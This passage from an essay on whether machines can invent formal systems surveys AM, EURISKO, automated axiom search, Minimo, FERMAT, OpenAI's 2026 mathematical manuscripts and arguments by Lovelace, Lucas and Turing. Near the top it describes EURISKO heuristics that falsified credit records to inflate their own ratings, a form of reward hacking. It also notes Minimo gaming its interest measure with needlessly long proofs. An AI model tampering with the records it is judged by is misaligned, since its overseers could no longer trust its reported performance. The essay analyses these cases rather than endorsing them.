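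During one run, Lenat saw the worth of a new heuristic keep rising, but the heuristic turned out to do nothing useful. It searched the new concepts for those with the highest worth and wrote its own name in their "My Creator" slots. If heuristic A had produced a concept worth 900 and heuristic B then overwrote the slot, the program's records would credit B with the concept, and B's rating would rise. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, in an online article about EURISKO, compare such heuristics to viruses, because the false credit led the program to use them more often.

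EURISKO varied its heuristics and kept those with high ratings, and a heuristic could get a high rating by changing the records from which the program calculated it. This didn't require any intention to deceive. It was possible because Lenat had stored heuristics, concepts and ratings in the same form and let heuristics alter all of them, which was also what allowed the program to improve its own methods.

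A bad fleet could not benefit from such a shortcut, because the simulated battle determined whether it won. Heuristics had no comparable test, so EURISKO had to infer their value from a record of what they had produced. In this case a person noticed the problem, but a system that improved itself without supervision would need a standard that its own changes could not corrupt. The same difficulty arises with present-day agents that rewrite their own code.

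### Doubts about the reported method

Nearly everything known about AM and EURISKO comes from Lenat, and other researchers found it hard to tell how the programs had achieved their results. In *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that researchers kept building large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which left others nothing to build on. They used AM as their example, granting that its performance was impressive but calling its techniques "somewhat obscure".

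Lenat's thesis itself gives some grounds for such doubts. AM got from "same size" to numbers by using Canonize, one of its 115 starting concepts, which came with its own heuristics. The discovery of numbers is therefore more or less surprising depending on what Lenat had put into Canonize. The thesis also says that AM received no help during its best run, yet the task list shows that the user supplied faster methods for finding square roots, factorisations and divisors. AM had already found examples of all three by slower methods, so the user probably saved it time rather than giving it the ideas, although two of the faster methods came just before AM discovered primes.

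Lenat and John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They attributed most of the complaints to miscommunication, but accepted that the thesis had left out some of AM's heuristics, which they considered the most serious problem. Because AM's entire method consisted of its heuristics, nobody could have rebuilt it from the published description and expected the same results.

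The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the experiments needed to find out what caused its successes and failures. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, gave Lenat more credit for following up his own work, though he noted that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed AM. He found it unusual that Lenat had gone back to explain the program's problems, since most AI projects were forgotten after a few impressive examples.

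For decades, outsiders could not check the programs themselves. Lenat said he had kept no copies. In November 2023, after his death, a programmer using the name White_Flame searched a public archive of old Stanford files for the file names that the thesis mentions. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that the search found AM, as well as files for EURISKO and Traveller. The archive had kept them behind a password while Lenat was alive. Another user has since run EURISKO on a modern version of the old Lisp system "with almost no changes".

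That settles whether a working program existed, but White_Flame reports no attempt to reproduce the winning fleets or AM's route to the primes. An attempt would take some care, because the EURISKO files are mixed with others and it is not obvious which belong to the program. If it succeeded, researchers could remove one heuristic at a time and see which discoveries disappear, which could answer Dietterich's question.

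### Why small changes stopped producing good ideas

Lenat and Brown also proposed a new explanation of AM's success, which is more interesting than their defence of the thesis. AM stored the definition of each concept as a short Lisp program, and many of its heuristics made small changes to such programs. A definition of equality in Lisp runs roughly as follows:

```
Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if
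    (a) their first elements are equal, and
    (b) what remains of one list equals what remains of the other.
```

If you delete line (a), the program no longer compares elements and only checks whether both lists end at the same point, meaning they have the same length. If you delete line (b), it checks whether the lists begin with the same element. Both results make sense. The task list shows that AM found both when it generalised equality, and the same-length test led to numbers.

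Lisp's designer based the language on the mathematics of functions and lists, so a short Lisp program often corresponds to a simple mathematical idea, and a slightly altered program to a related one. In most other notations, a random deletion produces nonsense. With Lisp, AM's heuristics could be fairly crude and still produce good concepts. Lenat had chosen Lisp because most AI researchers used it, and had not realised how much AM's success depended on it.

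The advantage faded as AM moved away from sets and lists. Later concepts needed longer definitions, and a small change to a long program usually breaks it. Adding heuristics by hand had helped so little for the same reason, since the new heuristics still had to work on definitions in which small changes no longer led to related ideas.

Heuristics were harder from the start, because one written in Lisp could fill a page or more, and deleting a random line almost never improved it. In EURISKO, Lenat divided each heuristic among many slots, such as one for the condition under which it applies and another for the action it recommends. Each slot contained something short, so a change to one slot again tended to produce a different but meaningful heuristic. The spill rules are a small example of this, since a slot for the reason turns a blind substitution into a sensible one.

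But the slots had to suit the field. Slots that work for fleets of ships may be useless for circuits, and then small changes produce nonsense again. The blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023) quotes an abstract in which Lenat and Brown rank finding a suitable representation among the main obstacles to building large AI programs. They next wanted EURISKO to extend its own set of slots as it entered new fields. In practice, according to Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, somebody had to enter many new concepts and heuristics for each field, which greatly limited the program. Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to build a vast store of everyday knowledge, which he had originally intended to help EURISKO.

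Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, doubts that we can infer much about all possible programs from the failure of AM and EURISKO. He describes a widespread view that unlimited self-improvement by a machine is a fallacy, and says that its supporters cite these two programs most often. He finds this ironic because the two came closest to the kind of learning that people wanted. He argues that evolution faces the same difficulty, because every new structure enlarges the space it has to search. By that reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it did not, he concludes that there must be some way to keep the search manageable as complexity grows.

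Hall does not identify that way, but Lenat and Brown's diagnosis suggests what EURISKO lacked. In Lenat's model, changing the representation was supposed to be the rarest step, and in practice Lenat mostly did it himself. Frege made a change of this kind when he replaced subject and predicate with a notation that could express nested "every" and "some". EURISKO could rewrite its heuristics, and in Traveller this apparently made it better at its task. But once its representation language no longer suited the subject, rewriting its heuristics was not enough to keep it improving.

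## Whether machines now invent formal systems or only prove theorems in them

AM could define concepts and state conjectures, but it could not prove anything. The strongest systems of 2026 are mainly known for proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company says they settle open problems in most areas of mathematics. People posed those problems and, over centuries, developed the language in which they are stated. To judge whether such a system does what Boole and Frege did, we have to distinguish several kinds of achievement.

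### Five kinds of achievement

Mathematicians can add something new in at least five ways, which differ in how much is fixed before they start:

| Achievement | What is fixed beforehand | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| New proof | The axioms, the vocabulary and the statement | Two odd numbers add up to an even one, because each leaves one dot over when you pair off its dots, and the two spare dots make a pair |
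| New conjecture | The axioms and the vocabulary | Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes |
| New definition | The axioms | A number is prime if it has exactly two divisors |
| New axioms for a known theory | The theorems that have to follow | One equation that yields all of Boolean algebra |
| New system with its own subject | At most a rough idea of the subject | Boole's letters, which stand for selections and obey xx = x |

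The table ranks the achievements by how much the inventor has to supply, which is closer than difficulty to what the 2010 commenter had in mind. Difficulty is a different measure, since AM's definition of the set of even primes required no great insight, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years.

### What a definition adds

In one sense a definition adds nothing, because it does not let you prove any statement in the old vocabulary that you could not prove before. Suppose a proof about addition and multiplication uses the word "prime". You can replace the word with "number above 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself", and then replace "divisor" with its own definition in terms of multiplication. The proof gets longer but remains a proof, and it now uses only the old vocabulary. A new axiom, however, can make more statements in that vocabulary provable, as Frege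 learned when his axiom about collections made everything provable.

But definitions can shorten proofs enormously. Take these three:

```
a = x × x
b = a × a
c = b × b
```

The letter c stands for a product of eight xs. Each further line doubles the number, so after 20 short lines a single letter stands for a product of 1,048,576 xs. Without the definitions, writing that product out would take more than a million symbols.

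Lemmas, which are results proved once and then cited, save steps in the same way. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer than proofs with them, and so quickly become too long for any search to find. Because a real prover has limited time, the theorems it can find depend on how good its definitions and lemmas are.

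### One equation for all of Boolean algebra

Computers produced new axioms for a known theory, Boolean algebra, more than twenty years ago. It normally has operations for "and", "or" and "not", but the Sheffer stroke can express all three on its own. The stroke is written x|y and means "not both x and y". "Not x" is x|x, and "x and y" is (x|y)|(x|y).

In 1913 Henry Sheffer gave three equations for the stroke from which the whole algebra follows. Together they have 43 symbols, not counting brackets. Mathematicians had known since 1973 how to construct a single equation that does the same work, but the method usually produced monsters, some with tens of millions of symbols. McCune, Veroff and colleagues (2002), in *Short Single Axioms for Boolean Algebra*, proved that this equation, with only 15, is enough:

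```
(x | ((y | x) | x)) | (y | (z | x)) = y
```

A truth table for it has eight rows. Here is the row where x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1:

1. y|x is 0|1 = 1, so (y|x)|x is 1|1 = 0.
2. The left half is therefore 1|0 = 1.
3. z|x is 1|1 = 0, so the right half, y|(z|x), is 0|0 = 1.
4. The whole left side is 1|1 = 0, which is the value of y.

The equation also holds in the other seven rows, so it is true, but many true equations are too weak to serve as the only axiom. McCune's theorem-proving program Otter derived Sheffer's three equations from this one, which shows that it is strong enough. The published derivation takes 66 steps, and few people would find it illuminating.

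The candidate came from Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, who sent the group 25 equations and asked whether Otter could prove that any of them was a single axiom. The list excluded equations that stay true under a wrong reading of the symbol |, meaning one that makes some theorem of Boolean algebra false, because such equations cannot imply the whole algebra. For example, if x|y meant "ignore y and take x", then (x|y)|(x|(y|z)) = x would be true, because the expression on the left begins with x, but the theorem x|y = y|x would be false. Wolfram's 25 were all the true equations of up to 15 symbols, apart from mirror images, that no wrong reading with four or fewer elements could eliminate. McCune and colleagues proved that two of them were single axioms and left 16 undecided.

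They also showed that no shorter equation for the stroke could serve as a single axiom. Their programs generated the shorter candidates and reduced them to eight, all of which hold in one four-element structure that is not a Boolean algebra. For "or" and "not", the group's programs did the whole search. They generated true equations, filtered them and gave Otter up to ten seconds to derive something useful from each one that remained. They found no single axiom with up to five "or" signs, but with six they found one of 22 symbols, and later nine more of the same length.

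Notation mattered throughout. Translating the 15-symbol axiom into "or" and "not" gives a true equation that is too weak to be a single axiom. McCune and colleagues report that another program, Waldmeister, can prove both of the stroke axioms if it has a defined symbol for negation. The definition seems to have made the proofs feasible for the program, although everything it can prove about the stroke with the definition was already provable without it.

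It is less clear who deserves the credit. The logician Matthew Szudzik once wrote that Wolfram was unable to prove the axiom, but formally retracted the statement in *Boolean Algebra/Simplicity* (2018). In an online exchange, Meiburg and Le Floch (2025) consider it quite likely that Wolfram found both axioms first and published later. The mathematics is not in doubt, because the Lean community, which maintains a library of proofs for the proof-checking language Lean, has a machine-checked version.

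These are new axioms, and programs did most of the work of finding and proving them, but the search was exploratory in Boden's sense. People had chosen the theory, the operations and the goal of a single short equation. They could test success exactly, by whether an equation implied the rest of the algebra and how many symbols it had. The result replaced the axioms of a known theory and, by design, left its theorems unchanged.

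### Minimo's conjectures

Exact tests are harder to find when a program must choose which statements deserve attention. Minimo, a program by Poesia and colleagues, does this in three small systems: propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. It is given only the axioms. Its language model starts with random weights and no training on human mathematics, so the researchers restrict it to symbols that can continue a well-formed statement.

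Minimo then alternates between stating conjectures and trying to prove them. The same model does both and learns from the results, so Minimo can change what it conjectures and how it searches for proofs. It cannot change the axioms or add definitions, and it does not keep proved theorems for later use.

The system treats a conjecture as interesting if it is hard but provable. When it finds a proof, it calculates how improbable the steps were under its current model. It labels a conjecture hard if its proof is among the least probable 10 per cent, and trivial if its proof is among the most probable half. The model then learns to aim for hard conjectures. As it gets better at proving, conjectures that were hard become easy, so it has to keep finding harder ones.

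At first, Minimo could prove only 10 to 20 per cent of its conjectures, so the researchers had it learn from its failures as well. For example, if it fails to prove its conjecture that 2 + 1 = 0 but derives 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, it treats the attempt as a successful proof of 2 + 1 = 3. Without this method, its conjectures became easy as training went on.

After five rounds of 200 conjectures each, Minimo's longest proof in group theory had grown from four steps to nine. Minimo had also become better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and an educational arithmetic game, none of which it had seen in training. This outside test confirms that Minimo optimised itself on a small scale.

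The conjectures themselves are much less impressive. The one with the nine-step proof reads, for any element g of a group,

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Here e is the group's neutral element, so multiplying by it changes nothing. Without the superfluous es, the statement reduces to "if e = (g⁻¹)², then e = (g⁻¹)²". Minimo had learned to make problems harder mainly by making them longer. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the fixed library, since human mathematicians reach deeper results by accumulating definitions and theorems. The measure of interest probably contributed too, because a trivial statement with a needlessly long proof is hard but provable, which is roughly what Minimo was rewarded for.

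Minimo produces new conjectures in the sense that nobody gave it the statements, but a mathematician would not want to prove any of those reported.

### Definitions scored against a textbook

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes FERMAT, a program that also forms definitions. It builds a theory step by step, using nine fixed rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, and passes the conjectures to an existing theorem prover. The rules derive from those of HR, a theory-formation program from around 2000.

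One rule puts "there is" in front of part of a concept. It turns "x times z is y" into "there is a z such that x times z is y", which means x divides y. Another rule counts the things that meet a condition, such as the divisors of a number. Fixing that count at two would give the primes, as in AM.

Such rules soon generate far more concepts than anyone could use, so FERMAT needs a score for interest. Lenat wrote AM's scoring by hand. Tsoukalas and colleagues instead had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write short scoring programs and improve them by evolutionary search. A scoring program did well if a run that followed it rediscovered many items from a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems in an introductory number theory book. The table shows the average number of items per one-minute run:

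| How the run scored interest | Starting from zero, "next number" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Simplicity, the best hand-written score | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Best of 64 programs that GPT-4o wrote without evolution | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| Evolved programs | 10.2 | 22.4 |
| Evolved programs that shared useful parts | 9.6 | 24.0 |

Evolution clearly helped, especially from the richer starting point. The last row differs little from the one above it, and its results varied a lot between runs. Some evolved programs reproduced scores from HR, such as one based on the balance between a concept's examples and non-examples. Others were new, such as a score for the variety of rules used to build a concept.

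FERMAT started from zero, "next number" and equality, and reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. When it started from basic arithmetic, it also reached powers and primes. It found few of the textbook's conjectures, and by the time it had primes, its theory was so large that useful steps involving them were hard to pick out from all the other possible steps. AM had also stopped making progress soon after it reached primes.

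The scoring programs have the same role as EURISKO's heuristics, but they could not raise their own ratings by tampering with the records, because they had no control over the textbook list. However, a concept earns a point only if people already value it. The experiment can therefore show that a program learned to recognise some of what people find interesting, but it could not have detected a valuable new definition.

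Tsoukalas and colleagues also leave open how a program might invent the rules themselves. FERMAT's definitions are new to the program, and its scoring programs are partly new to everyone, but FERMAT can define only what its thirteen rules allow, much as Browne's keywords limited Ludi.

Both experiments used little computing power and models far weaker than those of late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence about what is possible now. But interest is still hard to score. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (November 2026) aims to learn what makes results interesting to mathematicians, so that discovery systems can choose among what they produce. It cites Moonshine, a 2026 research agent built around generating conjectures.

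### Hundreds of proofs at once

People supplied the questions for OpenAI's model, so it didn't need to find interesting ones itself. The company reported *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026 and a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, in September. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts in 372 families, each covering one result. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the claims a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and an answer to the free group factor problem, which had been open since the 1940s.

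The model had received about 4,000 problems, and the released families correspond to roughly 9 per cent of them. An average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

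In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the collection four days after its release. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27 per cent. Only 78 results, or 21 per cent, are counterexamples, where the model had to find one object that disproves a general claim. Most of the others are general proofs.

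About 42 per cent of the main results come with a complete proof in Lean. People have to check the rest by hand, and the early corrections suggest that they will find mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research mathematics.

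### What Lean does not check

Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the given axioms and definitions, but it cannot check whether the definitions express what the author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but carelessly defines a prime as a number divisible by 1 and by itself. Every positive whole number fits that definition, which makes the theorem trivial, because 4 = 1 + 3, 6 = 1 + 5, and so on. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would not be about primes as mathematicians define them.

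When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's collection matched the original problems. The Navier–Stokes result gives reason to worry about this. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof of that result does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

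Lean also cannot show that a result is new. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results from August drew on ideas in the recent literature without properly citing them. Only specialists can recognise a borrowed idea in a proof of hundreds of pages, whereas any player could recognise Sumplete's rules in an earlier game.

Because of these gaps, some of the 372 results may turn out to be wrong or already known, but all of them are very unlikely to. If a good part of the collection holds up, machines can now find new proofs of statements that specialists had failed to prove for decades.

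### New concepts or only new proofs?

A proof can also contain other kinds of invention, such as new definitions and lemmas. Long proofs nearly always introduce some, and OpenAI's manuscripts probably do too. These definitions matter only if they are useful outside the proof the model made them for, as "prime" is useful far beyond the theorem in which someone first needed it.

Mathematicians' public reactions that autumn mostly concerned correctness, secrecy and understanding, and they do not settle whether machines now invent formal systems. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI had consulted called the release the start of a process and said people still needed time to understand the work and fit it into existing mathematics. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared a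 harsher statement by the Association for Human Mathematics. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the association described the release as a show of power and asked researchers to suspend their work with OpenAI. The association wants a science centred on human understanding.

Others were more struck by the ability. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had earlier said that AI systems had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within the year.

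Tao had made a more specific complaint in September, which Willison (2026) quotes. He wrote that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" it before the original research project has reached its full potential. The complaint makes most sense if a research project is supposed to yield more than the answer. Boole set out to express accepted syllogisms, and if a machine had given him a list of the valid ones, he might never have written the general theorems at the end of his book.

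At a meeting at the Royal Society on 29 October, many mathematicians criticised AI companies for flooding the field with papers that people can hardly read. When a proof is unreadable, it is hard to tell whether the model has invented new concepts. It may have used brute force, without the definition that would have shortened the argument, or it may have used definitions that work well but that nobody has learned yet. Frege's notation, for example, looked impenetrable to his contemporaries but contained one of the most important new concepts in the history of logic.

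The best sign that a concept is valuable would be other people using it for their own problems. OpenAI says its May 2026 disproof of a geometric conjecture by Paul Erdős has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science. This is the company's own account, and people can build on a proof without adopting a new definition from it. A few months is also too short a time to judge.

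I would expect some of the definitions in these manuscripts to turn out to be useful, simply because there are so many of them.

### A new system with its own subject

None of these programs has produced a system comparable to Boole's algebra or Frege's logic. McCune's programs worked on an algebra that was already well over a century old. Minimo started from the axioms of group theory. Sutskever had called inventing group theory a pretty high bar at the MIT panel. OpenAI's model answered questions that people had asked.

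A program can easily invent formal systems in the literal sense, by listing thousands of new sets of symbols and rules. It can also strengthen an existing system by a fixed procedure, such as adding the statement that the system is consistent. The rules of a board game form a formal system too, so Yavalath is a fair counterexample to the claim that computers don't invent formal systems.

But Yavalath's positions do not describe anything outside the game. Boole's equations describe classes of things, and Frege's formulas can express any statement of ordinary arithmetic. Both men began with a subject that existing notation handled badly, and they could judge a new notation by how well it fitted that subject. To do the same, a machine would have to find such a subject, or at least notice that its present notation was failing, and then build a better one.

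The proof announcement that comes closest to inventing a formal system concerns Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use this theory successfully in calculations about particles, but mathematicians have never been sure that its foundations are sound. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense. If the proof is correct, the model may have had to construct much of the missing foundation itself. Still, people had chosen the subject and specified what a solution must achieve. At the end of October, a committee of five physicists had the 1,147-page proof and wanted to be convinced of it before releasing it, so outsiders could not tell what it contained.

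Better provers should make it easier to test new systems, even if people still have to propose them. A present-day prover might well find a contradiction like the one in Frege's system in an afternoon, and it could also check whether a new system proves what it was meant to prove. It could not determine whether anyone needs the system, and there is still no test of that as exact as the one for a single axiom.

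## Whether open-ended invention can be carried out by an algorithm

No program has yet invented a formal system for a subject that needed one. Perhaps engineers have not found the right method, or perhaps no program could do it. The 2010 commenter, who doubted that invention is algorithmic, leaned towards the second view.

In one sense an algorithm can produce inventions. The exact rules of a board game can be written as a string of symbols, so a program that lists all strings in order of length will eventually print the rules of Go, the rules of every other game as good as Go, and Frege's axioms. But if the rules of Go take 200 symbols from an alphabet of 30, there are 30²⁰⁰ strings of that length, or about 10²⁹⁵, and nobody would call the program an inventor, because nothing in it picks out the good ones.

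The remaining questions are whether any algorithm could find and recognise worthwhile inventions in a reasonable time, and whether anyone has such an algorithm. Philosophers have mostly argued about the first. Failing to build such an algorithm for seventy years would not prove that none could exist.

### Lovelace's objection

The oldest argument is about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the engine (reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology). She warned readers not to exaggerate its powers, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

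Lovelace pointed out that the engine could evaluate a formula nobody had worked out, as long as somebody knew which operations to carry out. She even considered making up arbitrary mathematical laws and having the engine calculate the results, though she thought this would hardly be more than a philosophical amusement. In both cases, the engine works out the consequences of laws that people supply.

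Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out what machines can compute in principle, gave several replies in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He doubted that people could be sure their own work was original, since it might have grown out of what a teacher taught them. He also reported that machines often surprised him. People who know the rules of a system tend to forget that they may not know everything that follows from those rules. Browne, for example, knew every keyword in Ludi's language but had never thought of Yavalath.

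The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* calls this reply peculiar, because Lovelace had written about originating things and Turing's answer was about surprise. The criticism is fair, since a program can be unpredictable without inventing anything. Turing's own paper describes a small program of this kind that he had written. It answered any sixteen-digit number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict its replies from earlier ones.

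Turing's better reply was to suggest programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. He explained that a machine can learn even though its permanent rules describe everything it will ever do, because those rules can specify how to change other, temporary ones. He compared the permanent rules to the Constitution of the United States. AlphaGo later worked in this way. Its programmers gave it instructions for learning, which led it to play move 37, a move they did not know how to program directly.

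Turing compared an idea put into a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but above a critical size it grows. He thought most minds respond to an idea with less than one new idea on average, while a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be "super-critical" and keep having ideas, but admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his views. AM looks sub-critical, since its discoveries petered out soon after prime numbers. In Turing's plan for breeding better child machines, the experimenter's judgement replaced natural selection, so a person was still the evaluator.

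### The Gödel argument

A more technical argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any formal system S that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S proved G, S would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it cannot prove G, which means G is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this to argue that human minds are not machines:

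1. A machine follows a finite set of definite rules, so the arithmetical statements it can produce are the theorems of some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, the machine cannot produce S's sentence G.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot. Since this holds for every machine, no machine is a complete model of the mind.

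The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, he also concluded that consciousness must arise from quantum processes.

Most critics attack step 3. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true *if* S is consistent, so to assert G you must know that S is consistent. Mathematicians are confident of this for ordinary arithmetic, but Lucas needs it for a system that might describe his own mind. Gödel's second theorem says that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If we were machines, we could not prove our own consistency either, and so could not establish our own G. The philosopher Hilary Putnam put this objection to Lucas before the paper appeared.

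Lucas grants that people contradict themselves, but says these are mistakes that they correct when they notice them. Frege tried to correct the contradiction that Russell had found in his system, but his correction led to another one, so being willing to correct mistakes does not make someone consistent.

A machine could correct itself in the same way. The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that adopts unproved statements as provisional axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction, which is roughly how mathematicians came to trust set theory. Lucas replies that such a machine might adopt the negation of G by mistake, and that if it chose its axioms by definite rules, those rules would define a larger formal system with its own unprovable sentence. But this reply again assumes that a person could tell whether the larger system was consistent.

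Two more objections do not depend on doubts about consistency. Paul Benacerraf pointed out that the system describing a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to write down its G. The other objection comes from C. H. Whiteley, who proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Other people can assert it without difficulty, but this hardly shows that they have a different kind of mind from Lucas.

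Even if Lucas were right, that would show little about whether machines can invent. A machine that cannot assert its own Gödel sentence might still devise symbolic logic. Boole and Frege did their work decades before Gödel proved his theorem, so they did not need such a sentence.

### Adding consistency as an axiom

If a system cannot prove its own consistency, one can add its consistency as an axiom. Turing studied what happens when one keeps doing this in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), which grew out of his doctoral thesis:

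```
S0 = ordinary arithmetic
S1 = S0 and the axiom "S0 is consistent"
S2 = S1 and the axiom "S1 is consistent"
...
```

Each system proves something that the one before it cannot, and a machine can write out the series for as long as it runs. The series also continues beyond all the numbered systems. Combining their axioms gives a system called S-omega, and adding "S-omega is consistent" gives the next one. Mathematicians label these later stages with ordinals, numbers that extend counting past the whole numbers.

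At this point a choice arises. To write "S-omega is consistent" as a formula, you have to describe S-omega by a program that lists the systems it combines. Different programs can list the same systems, and Turing found that the choice of program affects what the next stage can prove. His trick works even for Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes:

1. Write a program P that checks the even numbers in turn. As long as it finds no exception, it lists S0, S1, S2 and so on.
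2. Let Q be the system that combines everything P lists, and let Q+ be Q with the added axiom "Q is consistent". If P ever finds an exception, it lists Q+. (A program can refer to its own text, so this definition works.)
3. Suppose the conjecture is false. Then Q contains Q+, so Q proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, Q must be inconsistent.
4. So if Q is consistent, the conjecture is true. Q+ has "Q is consistent" as an axiom and can follow this reasoning, so it proves the conjecture.

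This apparent short proof of Goldbach's conjecture is useless. If P finds an exception, Q+ is inconsistent and proves every statement, so you can trust Q+ only if you already know that P will never find one, which is the conjecture itself.

Turing showed that whenever all whole numbers pass some mechanical check, a suitable description leads to a system that proves they do. But no program can list all the genuine descriptions without also listing false ones, so a machine cannot pick out the genuine ones by a general rule. Turing called the ability to pick them out intuition. Nobody has shown that people can do so reliably either.

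A machine can therefore produce ever stronger formal systems without end. But after the first few stages the next one is predictable, and none of them introduces a new subject. The process is much less like the open-ended invention of Boole or Frege than its mathematical strength suggests.

### The uses of a screwdriver

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) bears more directly on invention. A screwdriver is for tightening screws, but you can also use it to open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. The researchers argue that nobody could list all its uses in advance, because they depend on what people want and the situations they are in.

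You can't deduce one use of an object from another. Knowing that an engine block is heavy enough to make a good paperweight doesn't tell you that you can crack coconuts on its hard corners. According to Roli and colleagues, a program works only with categories and operations that its designers have supplied, at least implicitly. It can combine them in huge numbers of ways, like Lego bricks, but it can't go beyond them, as a child can by cutting the bricks or taping them together. They conclude that no algorithm can discover really new uses, and that programs therefore can't reach human-level general intelligence.

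They apply the same reasoning to robots. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut using only an engine block. It might bump into the block and detect that it is hard, but how would it determine that the block's hardness matters here and its position does not? If the solution takes several steps, the robot has no sign that it is getting closer until the coconut cracks.

However, a program does not need a list of uses if it can try things and observe the results. EURISKO discovered the military value of a lifeboat this way, although nobody had listed it. Roli and colleagues argue that such a result may surprise us, but only because we had not worked out what was already implicit in the program's rules.

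That sets a very strict standard for novelty. If the physical processes in a brain follow laws that a computer could simulate, then everything Boole wrote was also implicit in the state of his brain and his surroundings. The argument separates people from programs only if living things do not follow such laws, and the lack of a complete list of uses does not show that they don't.

Turing answered a similar argument in 1950, that nobody can write rules of conduct for every situation, such as a traffic light showing red and green at once. He agreed, but pointed out that people might still obey laws of nature that fully determine their behaviour. In the same way, a finite process might keep finding new uses for a screwdriver even though nobody could list them all beforehand. This seems to me the best reply to Roli and colleagues, but it shows only that their conclusion does not follow, not how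 to build such a process.

Their argument is also harder to make for games and formal systems than for screwdrivers, because a program can list every set of exact rules. But nobody can list what those rules will be good for. Boole devised his algebra for reasoning about classes, for example, and in 1937 the American engineer Claude Shannon applied it to electrical switching circuits. So the difficulty is more in evaluating inventions than in generating them.

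Roli and colleagues also argue that algorithms cannot want anything, and Jaeger (2023) repeats the point in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. In their view, organisms maintain and repair themselves, so some things are good or bad for them, and this gives them goals of their own. A learning program, by contrast, improves according to a measure its designers chose.

Roli and colleagues say that a program's actions do not arise from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* takes this to be an obscure way of saying "memory", and notes that language models store gigabytes of what they have learned. That is a fair reply to the point about history, but it does not address self-repair.

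It is still unclear why a system would have to repair itself to invent a game. The participants in the study by Collins and her colleagues invented games only because researchers asked them to. MeepleLM has no needs of its own, and it learned its standard for judging games from people, as Roli and colleagues would expect. After learning from players' reviews, it could still rank unfamiliar games somewhat better than chance.

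They also admit that if no observation could distinguish real agency from a sophisticated imitation, their argument might have no practical importance. Anyone who only wants to know whether a machine will produce a game as good as Go could leave the question of agency aside.

### Changing the space as another search

In 2006 the British computer scientist Geraint Wiggins put Boden's ideas into a formal framework and concluded that transformational creativity does not require anything other than search, even though the inventor changes the space in which the search takes place.

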